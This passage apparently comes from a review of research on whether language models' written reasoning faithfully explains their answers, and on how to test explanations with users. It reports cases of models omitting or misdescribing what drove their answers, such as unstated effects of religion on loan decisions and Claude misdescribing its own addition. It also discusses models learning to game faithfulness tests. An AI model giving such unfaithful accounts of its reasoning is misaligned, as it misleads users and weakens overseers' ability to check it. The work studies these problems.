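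A model may reverse a borderline decision by chance, but chance reversals should go in both directions equally often. Arcuschin and colleagues therefore tested whether one direction was significantly more common. If $D^+$ is the number of applications accepted only with the characteristic, $D^-$ the number accepted only without it and $N$ the number of pairs, the effect is

$$\Delta=\frac{D^+-D^-}{N}$$

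They called an influence unmentioned if the model cited it as a reason in at most 30% of the pairs where the decision changed.

Claude Sonnet 4, for example, approved loans 3.7 percentage points more often when one added sentence gave the applicant a minority religion. It cited religion in 12.4% of the pairs where its decision changed. In one such pair, with identical financial details, it rejected the first version because of the applicant's debts relative to income. It approved the second, explaining that the applicant's creditworthiness outweighed the concern about debt. Either explanation would look reasonable to someone who checked it against the application, and only comparing the two versions suggests that religion played a part.

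At least one factor affected each model's decisions without appearing in its explanations. All the gender effects favoured women, and all the race or ethnicity effects favoured minorities. Most effects were small, at 1.5 to 6 points. In the loan decisions, three models also favoured applicants with better English, and two favoured a more formal tone. Some of these factors might be legitimate, and Arcuschin and colleagues use "bias" only to mean a systematic effect on the decision. Some pairs may also have differed in unintended ways, even though a quality check removed 42% of the suggested characteristics.

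Grok 4.1 Fast mentioned applicants' backgrounds much more often than the other models. It mentioned one characteristic related to race in 67.5% of its ordinary responses, compared with 6% for GPT-4.1. But in loan decisions, it described such details as irrelevant. The study counted these as mentions, although a model can call a factor irrelevant and still be influenced by it.

Reasoning models did not have a clear advantage here. In the loan task, explanations from QwQ-32B and a similar model without reasoning training left out the same number of influences. Chua and Evans's much better result for R1 may therefore depend on the kind of cue they planted.

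### Whether silence proves unfaithfulness

Zaman and Srivastava (2025) object in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* that an explanation can leave out a hint and still describe reasoning the model used. Since no readable explanation is complete, they would call many explanations that omit the hint incomplete rather than unfaithful.

They gave five open models hints that were attributed to a professor, placed in metadata or shown as black squares marking an option. They then selected the chains of thought that switched to the hinted answer without mentioning the hint, and applied two other tests of whether the written steps mattered to the answer. One test replaced the chain of thought with three dots. The other trained the model to forget individual steps, and a chain of thought passed if forgetting any one step changed the answer. The table adds up the published counts over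 all tasks and hints.

| Model | Passed when dots replaced the text | Passed when the model forgot a step |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 1,108 of 4,570 (24%) | 809 of 3,155 (26%) |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 302 of 745 (41%) | 304 of 400 (76%) |
| Llama 3 8B | 132 of 273 (48%) | 94 of 122 (77%) |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 32 of 890 (4%) | Not tested |
| Qwen3 32B | 151 of 587 (26%) | Not tested |
| All | 1,725 of 7,065 (24%) | 1,207 of 3,677 (33%) |

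The other tests reclassified as faithful between a quarter and a third of the chains of thought that had been judged not to mention the hint. The proportion varied a great deal between models and was lowest for the largest. Some of these chains may have mentioned the hint, because the judge found only 31% of the mentions that people found. Zaman and Srivastava repeated both tests on chains of thought that contained no words from the hint and got similar results.

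They also measured how much of a hint's effect passed through the written reasoning. Let $x$ be the question and $x_h$ the question with the hint, and let $c$ and $c_h$ be the chains of thought that the model wrote for each. If $p_h$ is the probability of the hinted answer, then

$$\text{direct effect}=\mathbb{E}[p_h(x_h,c)-p_h(x,c)]$$

$$\text{indirect effect}=\mathbb{E}[p_h(x,c_h)-p_h(x,c)]$$

A hint can affect the answer indirectly, by shaping the model's reasoning. To measure this effect, the researchers removed the hint from the question but kept the reasoning the model had written after seeing it. With the professor's hint, this reasoning made the hinted answer more likely in each of the three smallest models, although it never mentioned the professor. In one case, a model that had received a hint treated an "electrical path" as a physical path that had to be kept clear.

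A further experiment is less convincing. Zaman and Srivastava had the models answer each question many times and calculated the chance that at least one of $k$ chains of thought mentioned the hint. For Gemma and the professor, this reached almost 90% with 16 attempts, which they take as a sign that much of the silence is incompleteness. But Gemma had mentioned the professor in about 18% of its single answers that moved. If each attempt had an independent 18% chance, at least one of 16 would mention him about 96% of the time:

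$$1-(1-0.18)^{16}\approx 0.96$$

The rise is therefore no larger than repetition alone would produce. For the metadata and the black squares, the chance stayed low for most models, as would be expected even with repetition if they hardly ever mentioned those hints. Users also normally read only one explanation rather than 16.

Zaman and Srivastava are right that written reasoning can still be relevant to the answer when it omits a hint. A reader may be able to follow that reasoning and find the weak step, such as the misread electrical path. But she can't trace the answer to a professor the explanation doesn't mention. Arcuschin and colleagues similarly argue that such omissions impair oversight whether or not the model is deliberately concealing anything.

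The omissions in these tests also matter because the researchers count only hints that changed the answer. Suppose a bank's model rejects a woman's loan application because of her debts, but would have approved it if she had belonged to another religion. The explanation may correctly describe the role of her debts but leave out the effect of her religion, which she would most want to challenge. She could discover that effect only if someone submitted the same application with a different religion, preferably several times.

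## Tests that alter the written reasoning or look inside the model

Changing the applicant's religion on a loan application and resubmitting it can reveal an influence that the explanation left out, but it doesn't show whether the stated reasons played any part in the decision. If a bank's model writes a chain of thought about the applicant's debts and then rejects her, that reasoning may have led to the rejection, or the outcome may have been fixed before the model wrote it. To find out, researchers alter the written reasoning or intervene inside the model.

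Outsiders rarely have the access to commercial models that both kinds of test require. Most of the recent studies therefore use open models with 26 billion parameters or fewer, and their figures may not hold for the leading systems.

### Changing the chain of thought

*Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham and colleagues at Anthropic, 2023) describes four ways to alter a chain of thought. In an invented example, a model works out 17 × 24 by writing that 17 × 20 is 340, 17 × 4 is 68, and 340 + 68 is 408. The researcher changes this text and has the model answer again.

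| Change | Example | Expected result if the answer depends on the reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Cut the text short | Stop after "17 × 20 is 340" | The answer changes |
| Insert a mistake | Replace 68 with 58 and let the model continue | The answer changes, probably to 398 |
| Paraphrase | Write "twenty seventeens make 340" and let the model continue | The answer stays the same |
| Replace the text with filler | A row of dots | The answer changes |

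Paraphrasing the reasoning tests whether the answer depends on the meaning of the reasoning or on its exact wording. Replacing the reasoning with dots tests whether the model benefits only from the extra computation that longer text allows. Lanham and colleagues found that the models they tested, which are now obsolete, relied heavily on their written reasoning for some tasks and mostly ignored it for others. On most tasks, larger models relied on it less.

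A change can also make an answer less likely without replacing it. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization*, therefore measure how far the probability of the original answer falls:

$$\text{score}=p_{\text{before}}-p_{\text{after}}$$

If an inserted mistake lowers the probability of 408 from 0.9 to 0.6, the score is 0.3, even though 408 is still the most likely answer. The ideal score for a paraphrase is 0.

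### What an unchanged answer means

If the model still answers 408 after someone changes 68 to 58 in the written reasoning, that reasoning may not have affected the answer. But the model may also have corrected the mistake, or it may be able to reach 408 in more than one way. Similarly, a traveller who checks her train on both her phone and the station board will catch the same train if either one fails. Removing one source at a time would suggest that neither mattered, although she used both.

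Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) point out in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* that models can reason without writing anything down, which confounds tests of this kind. The problem may grow, since OpenAI predicts in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) that models will become harder to monitor through their written reasoning as they become more capable.

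A changed answer is also ambiguous. When a row of dots replaces the reasoning, the model may answer differently because the input is unusual rather than because it needed the missing steps.

Reasoning can clearly affect a model's answer and still poorly explain what caused that answer. Cheah and colleagues call the answer's dependence on the reasoning causal faithfulness, and the accuracy of the explanation explanatory faithfulness. The model that misread "electrical path" after receiving a hint gave reasoning that had causal faithfulness but lacked explanatory faithfulness.

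### The commitment boundary

Scalena and colleagues used truncation to find out when a model settles on its answer. They had three open models (gpt-oss-20b, Qwen3-14B and gemma-4-26B) solve competition mathematics problems, logic puzzles and graduate-level science questions. Then they cut each chain of thought after every sentence in turn and made the model answer immediately.

Let $p_i$ be the probability of the model's preferred answer after $i$ sentences, measured on the first piece of text in that answer. The effect of sentence $i$ is

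$$\Delta_i=p_i-p_{i-1}$$

and the commitment boundary is the sentence with the largest $\Delta_i$. In an invented example, the probabilities after zero to five sentences are 0.20, 0.25, 0.30, 0.90, 0.92 and 0.93. The third sentence adds 0.60, far more than any other, so it is the boundary.

Real chains of thought often look like this. For gpt-oss-20b, the largest jump was typically 4.6 times as large as the second largest. The position of the boundary depended more on the model than on the task. For gpt-oss-20b, it came after 43% to 68% of the text on average, depending on the task, while for gemma-4-26B it often came after only 13% to 23%.

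Before the boundary, the models sometimes became confident in another answer and then abandoned it. On the mathematics problems, gpt-oss-20b's chains with at least one such false start were more than twice as long as those without. When it solved the same problem several times, its false starts tended to involve the same wrong answers at about the same points, so they were not just random.

Scalena and colleagues call the text after the boundary epiphenomenal, meaning it accompanies the answer without affecting it. This text often contains doubts and second checks. By this measure, the answer is already fixed when they appear, though a reader who sees the model write that it should double-check would naturally think the answer was still open.

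They also changed some numbers in gpt-oss-20b's solutions to problems from a 2025 mathematics competition, adding or subtracting up to 5. The table shows how often the answer stayed the same.

| Share of numbers changed | Changes before or at the boundary | Changes after the boundary |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 61% | 95% |
| 50% | 27% | 72% |

Numbers up to the boundary clearly mattered more than later ones, but the comparison exaggerates the difference. When Scalena and colleagues changed the earlier numbers, they also removed everything after the boundary, so the model could not correct itself. When they changed the later numbers, the model still had the correct earlier reasoning.

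"Epiphenomenal" also seems too strong. Changing half of the later numbers altered 28% of the answers, so the model was still using that part of the text. A check that finds no error leaves the answer unchanged. To show that a check does nothing, a researcher would have to plant errors before it and see whether the model ever catches one.

The average position of the boundary also applies only to some questions, because Scalena and colleagues dropped questions that a model answered correctly without reasoning and kept only chains of thought that raised the probability of the answer by at least 0.5. On easier questions, a model's answer may be fixed before it writes the first sentence of reasoning.

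The point at which a model reaches its final answer seems to be detectable from its internal activity, which a user who reads only the text cannot see. Scalena and colleagues trained small classifiers to recognise this point from that activity. Stopping the model there shortened its reasoning by up to 55% with little loss of accuracy.

### Making a model forget a step

Deleting a sentence from a chain of thought doesn't delete the knowledge behind it. In Sun and colleagues' experiments, the correct answer to a multiple-choice question about a good strategy to improve health is a spa trip. If the model writes that rest is good for health and a researcher removes the sentence, the model's parameters still encode that fact.

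Tutek and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness by Unlearning Reasoning Steps*, therefore change the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts and that hold what the model has learned. Their test works like this:

1. Divide the chain of thought into steps.
2. For one step, train a copy of the model to find the step's important words less likely, while keeping its predictions about unrelated text close to the original.
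3. Ask the copy the same question.
4. Repeat with a fresh copy for every other step.

As in the version that Zaman and Srivastava used, a chain of thought passes if forgetting any one step changes the answer. Sun and colleagues also calculate the share of steps that do so. If $T$ is the number of steps, $y$ the original answer and $y_i$ the answer after the model has forgotten step $i$, then

$$\text{share}=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T}\mathbf{1}[y_i\neq y]$$

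If forgetting two of five steps changes the answer, the chain passes the original test and has a share of 0.4.

This test makes it harder for the model to recover the missing information from memory, but a model that has stored two separate reasons to choose the spa trip may still give the same answer after losing either one. The test also can't detect an influence that the chain of thought never mentions, such as the loan applicant's religion, because it starts from the written steps.

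Sun and colleagues add that unlearning works poorly for mathematics and computer code. Numbers and plus signs appear throughout both, so a model that has unlearned them in one step may fail at unrelated calculations. They also report that the method is slow, taking an average of 20 minutes per question on a powerful processor, compared with about 0.04 seconds for truncation.

### How a model added 36 and 59

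Researchers can also change a model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing an input. In activation patching, they run the model on two inputs and copy some of the activations from one run into the other. With the shop photographs, they could copy activations from the run with the "closed" sign into the run with the "open" sign. If the answer changes to "no", the copied activations carried information that the model used. Repeating this with activations from different parts of the model shows where the information about the sign affects the answer.

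Circuit tracing is meant to give a fuller account of how a model reaches an answer. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic built a more readable approximation of Claude 3.5 Haiku out of features, which are patterns of activity that respond to something recognisable, such as a number ending in 6. They then traced which features contributed to which others between the input and the answer.

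One of their cases was the sum 36 + 59. Claude answered 95, and the trace showed two paths running side by side:

- One path estimated the size of the sum, at roughly 92.
- The other worked out the last digit. A number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5.

Claude combined an estimate of about 92 with a last digit of 5 to get 95. But when the researchers asked how it had got the answer, it described the method children learn at school: add 6 and 9 to get 15, carry the 1, then add 3, 5 and 1 to get 9.

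Anyone who can add can follow the steps in this explanation and confirm the answer, but the explanation misdescribes the model's computation, since the trace showed no carried 1. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model learned to explain addition by imitating human explanations, and learned to add separately during training. One would expect this from Jacovi and Goldberg's objection to learned explanations.

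Claude gave this explanation after answering, and might have used the carrying method if it had written out the steps first. The tracing method studies an approximation of the model rather than the model itself, and Lindsey and colleagues report that it gave them satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

### Removing shared concepts

The addition case took detailed work on a single prompt. In *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried to automate a related test on five open models with up to 9 billion parameters. Each model answered a question twice, once directly and once after a chain of thought. The researchers tested whether the two answers involved the same internal concepts and whether those concepts affected the direct answer.

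To identify concepts, they used a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites a model's activations as a long list of features, most of them zero. Ideally, each feature corresponds to one concept. They recorded the features that were active in both runs at the point where the model gives its answer, and then subtracted their contribution from the activations in the direct run. If $r$ stands for the original activations, $r'$ for the activations without the shared features and $\hat y$ for the model's answer, the effect is

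$$\Delta p=P(\hat y\mid r)-P(\hat y\mid r')$$

Removing the shared features lowered the answer's probability far more than removing the same number of randomly chosen features that were active in only one run. The effect was usually largest in the middle to late layers.

Overlap between the two runs poorly predicted this effect. Cases with above-average overlap had an above-average effect about 54% of the time, barely above the 50% expected by chance. Researchers who find the same concepts in the reasoning and in the direct answer therefore still have to test whether those concepts matter to the answer. Wang and colleagues also found that some concepts that mattered to the answer never appeared in the written reasoning.

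A large $\Delta p$ may be weaker evidence of a faithful chain of thought than they suggest. They studied only cases where the model gave the same answer with and without the reasoning. If that answer was option B, features that represent "option B" would be active in both runs, and removing them would make B less likely. This would happen even if the model had chosen B at the start and wrote the reasoning to fit.

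### Turning activations into words

Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection*, translate activations into vocabulary to detect unfaithful reasoning. Their system, VERITAS, uses a method called the Jacobian lens. Suppose $h$ is a model's internal state at layer $\ell$, partway through the network. The lens gives a probability for each word:

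$$\text{softmax}\big(W\,\text{norm}(J_\ell h)\big)$$

The matrix $J_\ell$ estimates how a state at layer $\ell$ affects the final layer, averaged over a large body of ordinary text. $W$ is the model's table for converting final states into word scores, "norm" rescales the numbers, and "softmax" turns the scores into probabilities. The result shows which words the internal state makes the model more likely to write, now or later.

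VERITAS learns from pairs of chains of thought about the same question, one labelled faithful and one unfaithful. For each layer and each stage of the reasoning, it finds the words most closely associated with the faithful examples. It measures how strongly those words are present in a new chain, and how this changes across layers and over the course of the reasoning. A simple classifier uses these measurements to predict whether the new chain is faithful.

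In the faithful examples, the internal words stayed close to the context of the question, and words related to checking became more common towards the end. In the unfaithful ones, words related to explaining and reporting replaced the context words early on. This fits the idea that the model has stopped working on the problem and is writing up a conclusion. But faithful and unfaithful chains may also differ in other ways, such as how often they reach the right answer, and the classifier could be responding to those differences.

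Wang, He and colleagues compared methods by balanced accuracy, which is the average of a method's accuracy on faithful chains and its accuracy on unfaithful chains. Guessing scores 0.50. The table gives averages over five sets of examples from the model Qwen3.

| Method | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|
| A language model that reads the chain of thought | 0.575 |
| Truncation | 0.607 |
| Tracking the answer's probability through the reasoning | 0.655 |
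| VERITAS | 0.749 |

The abstract reports a relative gain of 28.4% over a language-model judge, a difference of about 16 percentage points. VERITAS still misclassifies about a quarter of the chains. On biology questions from a very hard exam, truncation scored 0.505, no better than guessing, and the version of VERITAS that uses only location and change scored 0.603.

The language-model judge's poor result is relevant to users because the judge had roughly the same information they have, the text alone. However, the labels are uncertain because there is no direct record of the reasoning. VERITAS produces words, but a user would need a specialist to turn them into a clear statement about the answer she received.

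### Whether the measures agree

Parcalabescu and Frank (2024) found that tests based on changing the text often gave different results for the same chains of thought, which suggests that the tests do not all measure the same property. They concluded that these tests measure the consistency of a model's outputs rather than its inner workings.

Sun and colleagues used training to examine whether different tests measure the same thing. If two tests do, training a model to score better on one should also improve its score on the other. The researchers had a model write several chains of thought for each question, scored them with one test, and trained the model to write more like the highest-scoring one. In half of the training runs, the model also learned to avoid writing like the lowest-scoring one. They then scored the trained model on the other tests.

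The table, compiled from the detailed results in Sun's thesis, shows how many of 12 training runs improved each score. The runs cover three models with 4 to 8 billion parameters, two sets of multiple-choice questions and two training methods.

| Trained on | Truncation | Inserted mistake | Filler | Paraphrase | Unlearning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truncation | 12 | 8 | 10 | 7 | 10 |
| Inserted mistake | 8 | 9 | 9 | 4 | 9 |
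| Filler | 10 | 6 | 10 | 8 | 10 |
| Paraphrase | 10 | 7 | 9 | 12 | 11 |
| Unlearning | 11 | 8 | 11 | 6 | 12 |

Training on one of the four text-based tests improved scores on another in 96 of 144 cases. About 72 would have improved if the scores had moved at random, so the tests have something in common but are not interchangeable. Most average gains were also small, below 0.05 on scales that run from −1 to 1 or from 0 to 1.

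The inserted-mistake and paraphrase tests conflicted most. Training a model to react to mistakes in its reasoning made its paraphrase score worse in 8 of 12 runs. A model that learns to react to altered text seems to react to harmless alterations as well. In principle, a model could do well on both tests by changing its answer when the meaning changes but not when only the wording does.

Sun and colleagues conclude that training on the unlearning test carries over more reliably to the text-based measures than the reverse. They count improvements in 47 of 55 comparisons (85%), against 40 of 48 (83%) in the other direction. The 55 include comparisons on a further measure, which looks at whether the input words that mattered to the answer also mattered to the reasoning. But they leave out a run in which the model got worse on all four text-based tests in the table. Sun and colleagues excluded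 that run because its results were exceptionally poor, yet they kept the corresponding runs for the other tests. Including it lowers the first count to 48 of 60 (80%), so the advantage disappears.

Their examples suggest another reason for caution. Before training, one model chose the spa trip but wrote that spas mainly offer beauty treatments and stress relief, which might not improve health. After training, it wrote that a spa trip means rest, and that rest promotes health. Sun and colleagues attribute most of the gains on text-based tests to closer matches like this between reasoning and answer. The new reasoning supports the answer better, and removing it would probably lower the answer's probability by more. But a model that had become better at justifying answers it had already chosen would also write this.

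Calling a model's reasoning "80% faithful" means little without naming the test. In one experiment, Sun and colleagues combined two versions of Llama 3.1 8B, one trained on truncation and one on filler. The truncation score improved from 0.12 to 0.38, but the paraphrase score moved from −0.02 to −0.04, slightly further from the ideal of 0. A developer who published only the truncation score would hide that decline.

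Reporting several tests is better than reporting one, but agreement between them would not prove that they are right. For example, the text-based tests could all give the same wrong result for a model that can reach its answer in two ways. Sun and colleagues do not claim to have validated any of the measures.

### Training models to explain themselves faithfully

Cheah and colleagues used rewards to teach models to mention inserted words only when those words had changed the answer. They also trained models simply to detect which insertions had changed the answer.

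These models learned from labelled examples to answer yes or no when asked whether an insertion had changed their decision. They became fairly good at this, with correlations of more than 0.66 between their predictions and the truth. But when asked to explain their decisions, they still struggled to mention insertions they had correctly identified as influential. A model's explanation can therefore omit an influence that the model could report if asked directly.

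The rewards did improve explanations, but a model might also earn them by copying most of the question into its explanation whenever an insertion seemed important, or by writing very little to avoid mentioning the wrong word. Cheah and colleagues looked for unusual amounts of copying and suspicious differences in length, and concluded that the models were doing neither. The reward still checks only one inserted word or phrase at a time, so the rest of the explanation could be false without affecting it.

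Liu, Zhang and Lei (2026), in *Reasoning in Two Dimensions*, instead define faithfulness through the links between written steps. For each step, they identify the earlier steps that it logically needs. They then estimate how much the model's prediction of that step depends on all the earlier text, and how much of this dependence the needed steps account for. If $D_{\text{needed}}$ is the part they account for and $D_{\text{other}}$ the rest, both added up over the whole chain and the final answer, then

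$$\text{unfaithfulness}=\frac{D_{\text{other}}}{D_{\text{needed}}+D_{\text{other}}}$$

In the multiplication example, the final sum needs 340 and 68. Suppose the model had also written at the start that the answer was probably about 400. If that guess made 408 more likely even given 340 and 68, it would add to $D_{\text{other}}$.

Models were less certain of their answers when this kind of unfaithfulness was high, but it was only weakly or inconsistently related to whether the answers were correct. A correct answer is therefore poor evidence that a model followed its stated argument. Liu and colleagues also developed training methods based on the links between steps, which improved the properties they targeted without reducing accuracy.

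However, their measure takes the question as given and captures only how the written steps depend on each other. If the question contains a professor's hint, the hint could shape every step without adding anything to $D_{\text{other}}$. A model could learn to follow its written argument closely and still leave out what led it to that argument.

Training on any of these measures also makes the measure less useful as a check, because the model may have learned to pass the test in a way its designers did not foresee. To learn whether a model's explanations have become more faithful, developers need to keep some tests out of training and choose ones that would catch different failures. For a model trained to mention inserted words, they could change its written reasoning or trace its activations.

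## Designing a user study of traceability

Tests on a model can show that its explanations are accurate, but a developer who advertises traceable answers also has to show that users can trace them. Suppose a shop wants to test a chatbot that answers customers' questions about refunds and explains each answer. The refund policy is several pages long, and one rule lets customers return headphones within 30 days if they have a receipt and have left the box sealed. A customer bought headphones 12 days ago, opened the box and lost the receipt. The chatbot tells her she can't get a refund and gives a reason.

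### Choosing what to measure

The shop first has to decide which kind of tracing it wants to test, because each needs a different task.

| Tracing the answer to | Task | Example of success |
|---|---|---|
| The evidence | Decide whether the answer is right, with the policy available | The participant finds the rule about headphones and accepts the refusal |
| The steps of the argument | Find the faulty step, if there is one | The participant notices that 5 April is not within 30 days of 3 March |
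| The computation | Predict the chatbot's answer to a changed question | The participant correctly predicts what it will answer if the customer finds her receipt |

Some explanations in the argument task should have no faulty step, or participants will learn to pick one every time. In the prediction task, researchers should clearly instruct participants, as Hong and Roth did, to predict the chatbot's answer rather than give their own. Accurate predictions are evidence that participants traced the computation only if tests on the model also support the explanation.

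The rest of this design uses the evidence task. The main measure is how often participants accept wrong answers. The shop also needs to know how often they accept right ones, so that it can calculate $d'$ and doesn't mistake general suspicion for skill.

People can reject a wrong answer by luck, so the shop could ask participants to mark the passage that settles the question. It should ask this only about the last reply, after the participant has decided, because asking earlier would prompt her to look for passages, which customers might not do.

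### Four versions of each reply

The shop assigns each participant at random to one of four versions and shows her that version throughout.

| Version | Text after "No, you can't have a refund" |
|---|---|
| Answer only | None |
| Placebo | "The policy determines who can have a refund, and your purchase doesn't meet its conditions." |
| Unfaithful explanation | "The policy doesn't allow refunds on headphones if the customer has opened the box." |
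| Real explanation | "The policy doesn't allow refunds on headphones if the customer has no receipt." |

Comparing the real explanation with the answer alone measures the total effect of adding the explanation, which the shop needs to know before launch. Comparing it with the placebo measures the effect of the explanation's content.

For the unfaithful version, the shop needs an explanation that tests with changed inputs have shown to be wrong. Suppose the chatbot repeatedly approves the refund when the customer has opened the box but has a receipt, and refuses it when the box is sealed but she has no receipt. The refusal then depends on the missing receipt, so an explanation that cites the opened box would be unfaithful.

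Both explanations cite a real condition that the customer fails to meet, so she can't tell from the policy which one is faithful. But a reader of the unfaithful explanation would wrongly expect the chatbot to refuse even if the customer found her receipt, so the unfaithful explanation is most useful in the prediction task. In the evidence task, it may work as well as the real explanation. If it does, the shop will know that success at checking answers is not evidence of faithfulness.

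*My, my, how can I resist you?*, by Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, compared giving people no explanation with giving them plausible but unfaithful explanations of whether songs had won or lost the Eurovision Song Contest. A study also needs a faithful explanation to isolate the effect of faithfulness. Shymanski and colleagues warn against using false explanations as a baseline, which makes sense because false explanations may do harm and so make the real ones look good by comparison. The placebo is a better baseline for measuring the effect of content.

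### The evidence for placebo controls

The idea of a placebic explanation comes from an experiment at a library copying machine. Langer, Blank and Chanowitz (1978), in *The Mindlessness of Ostensibly Thoughtful Action*, studied 120 people about to use the machine. An experimenter asked each of them for permission to go first, giving no reason, a real reason ("because I'm in a rush") or an empty one ("because I have to make copies"). The favour counted as small if the experimenter had fewer pages to copy than the other person, and big if the experimenter had more. The table shows how many people agreed.

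| Favour | No reason | Empty reason | Real reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 60% | 93% | 94% |
| Big | 24% | 24% | 42% |

The empty reason worked as well as the real one for small favours, but had no effect for big ones. The effect for small favours comes from a small sample, in which 9 of 15 people agreed without a reason and 14 of 15 agreed with the empty one.

*Mindlessness or mindfulness* (1984) reports two later attempts to repeat the experiment, with 42 and 96 people, and neither reproduced the original result. In a related experiment, people agreed less often when the experimenter claimed not to want to wait than when the experimenter claimed to feel really sick, so they seem to have paid attention to the reason. These studies were also small, but together they make the original finding doubtful.

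Eiband, Buschek and colleagues (2019) tested placebic explanations in software in *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems*. Thirty people used a mock-up of a nutrition app to plan meals for an imaginary mother who wanted to lose weight and disliked salad. Ten saw no explanations, ten saw placebic ones, such as "We need these details because they are necessary for the algorithm," and ten saw real ones. Both groups that saw explanations mostly reported more trust than the group that saw none, and the two groups gave similar ratings. When the app recommended salad for lunch, four people in each of these two groups chose it, but nobody in the group without explanations did.

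With ten people per group, a difference of four to zero could be due to chance ($p\approx 0.09$ on an exact test). The placebo also had some content, because it promised users the best result if they followed the recommendation. Three people in the placebo group who decided against the salad mentioned this promise.

Larger experiments have not shown that placebos make people more satisfied. In the Social Security study, Shymanski and colleagues found no significant difference in satisfaction with the practice section between people who saw placebos and people who saw no explanations. The two groups' average test errors were equivalent to within half a year.

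In *Not All Explanations are Created Equal*, Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025) also found that placebo explanations did not increase satisfaction when used to teach chess tactics. One placebo was "This move is the most advantageous", while a real explanation might point out that a pawn was attacking the king and a rook at once. But during practice, people who saw placebos scored significantly higher than people who saw no explanations, and about as high as people who saw real ones. People who had seen real explanations did significantly better than the placebo group only in a later test without help. If the researchers had measured only practice scores, without a placebo group, they might have credited the content of the explanations with a benefit that empty text also produced.

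The chess study also shows how versions can differ by accident. Whenever an explanation appeared, the rest of the screen blurred for a moment, so people without explanations were interrupted less often, which mattered because the score depended partly on speed. A placebo that is about as long as the real explanation and appears in the same way avoids this problem.

In *Quality Without Usefulness*, Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues (2026) made placebos by swapping explanations between items. Two language models judged how large the errors were in forecasts of a household's weekly electricity use. Their average confidence, on a five-point scale, was 3.81 without an explanation, 3.90 with one written for a different week and 3.95 with the right one. Lukassen and colleagues conclude that the presence of text raised confidence, whatever its content. But the increase with swapped explanations narrowly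 missed statistical significance ($p=0.051$), so the conclusion is stronger than the data support.

Swapping explanations would not work for the refund chatbot, because customers would notice if an answer about headphones came with an explanation about a kettle. In *The Effects of Meaningful and Meaningless Explanations on Trust*, Nourani, Kabir and colleagues (2019) found that people underestimated an image classifier's accuracy when its explanations made little sense to them. A nonsensical placebo could therefore lower trust and make the real explanation look better than it is.

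The evidence that empty explanations make people trust a system is thus weak. A placebo is still worth including, because without one the shop can't separate the effect of an explanation's content from the effect of more text on the screen. Most of the studies reviewed in *A Multidisciplinary Survey and Framework for Design and Evaluation of Explainable AI* (Mohseni, 2018) compared explanations only with no explanation.

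### Choosing the questions

The shop should use the chatbot's real answers, each with its original explanation, because planted errors may be easier or harder to spot than natural ones. Staff can check several hundred replies against the policy, then sample at random from both the right and the wrong ones. If they instead pick the most deceptive errors, the study will overstate how often people accept wrong answers in actual use.

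If the chatbot is wrong 5% of the time, a participant would have to judge about 80 replies to see four wrong ones. A practical compromise is to show each participant 12 replies, eight right and four wrong. Palod and colleagues used equal numbers of right and wrong answers, because every kind of explanation looks good when nearly all the answers are right.

The shop can then adjust the results to the chatbot's actual error rate. If $e$ is the error rate, $H$ the share of right answers that people accept and $F$ the share of wrong answers that they accept, then

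$$\text{share of accepted answers that are wrong}=\frac{eF}{eF+(1-e)H}$$

If a third of the answers in a study are wrong, and people accept 80% of the right answers and 40% of the wrong ones, 20% of the answers they accept will be wrong. With the same acceptance rates and an error rate of 5%, the figure falls to 2.6%. It may be higher in practice, because people who rarely meet errors may be less alert to them.

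The set of wrong answers should be large, perhaps 40. Each participant should see four of them, and each answer should appear in all four versions. If everyone sees the same four answers, the results may reflect their peculiarities. Palod and colleagues compromised by mixing fixed and random problems, which let them compare groups on identical problems without relying entirely on a small set.

The questions should also include unusual cases, such as a gift bought abroad, because explanations can affect them differently. Lukassen and colleagues made some forecasts unreliable by altering the past electricity figures behind them. The language models identified 30% of these forecasts as unreliable without an explanation and only 15% with one.

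Lukassen and colleagues take this to mean that explanations reduced the models' ability to flag unreliable forecasts. But the models also called ordinary forecasts reliable more often with an explanation (98.3%) than without one (95.0%). These figures give a $d'$ of about 1.1 in both cases, so the explanations seem to have made the models more likely to call any forecast reliable, without much effect on how well they told unreliable forecasts from ordinary ones. The shop would reach the same mistaken conclusion if it looked only at wrong answers.

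### Participants, pay, time and tools

Participants should be able to follow the explanations but find the questions hard to answer without them. If they know the policy by heart or can't understand it, the four versions will seem to work equally well. *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (2022), a survey of user studies, likewise recommends participants with some background knowledge, but not enough to bias their performance.

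Ordinary customers are suitable participants for a study of the refund chatbot. In a pilot, the shop can ask some of them to answer the questions using only the policy. If nearly all of them answer correctly within a minute, the questions are too easy.

If staff will use the chatbot, the shop should test it on staff. Professionals are harder to recruit, so researchers often need to get more data from each one, as in the X-ray study, where every doctor saw all four versions. Researchers can then compare each person's decisions across versions, so they need fewer people. But someone who has just read several empty explanations may stop reading the real ones.

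Participants should earn the same bonus for rejecting a wrong answer as for accepting a right one, because a larger bonus for catching errors would make them more suspicious. The bonus also has to keep people trying after a mistake. In the pilot for the chess study, Shymanski and colleagues paid a bonus only for puzzles solved without errors, and people stopped taking care after their first mistake. The researchers then deducted 20% of a puzzle's bonus for each mistake.

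Even a well-designed bonus may make participants more careful than customers asking about a cheap item. With no bonus, participants may click through without reading, which customers with money at stake probably wouldn't do.

A tight time limit forces people to rely on the explanation, while unlimited time lets them read the whole policy for every question. In the Social Security study, participants had 7.5 minutes for ten cases, or 45 seconds each, which is too little time to search a long document. The shop should time people in the pilot, set a limit that most of them can meet comfortably, and report how long participants took.

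Whether to allow outside tools depends on the research question. Palod and colleagues wanted to isolate the effect of the text, so they simulated a setting in which participants could not check the answer. A study of tracing answers to evidence must give participants the evidence. The shop should put the policy one click away, record who opens it, and ask participants not to consult other chatbots, because otherwise the study would partly be testing those chatbots.

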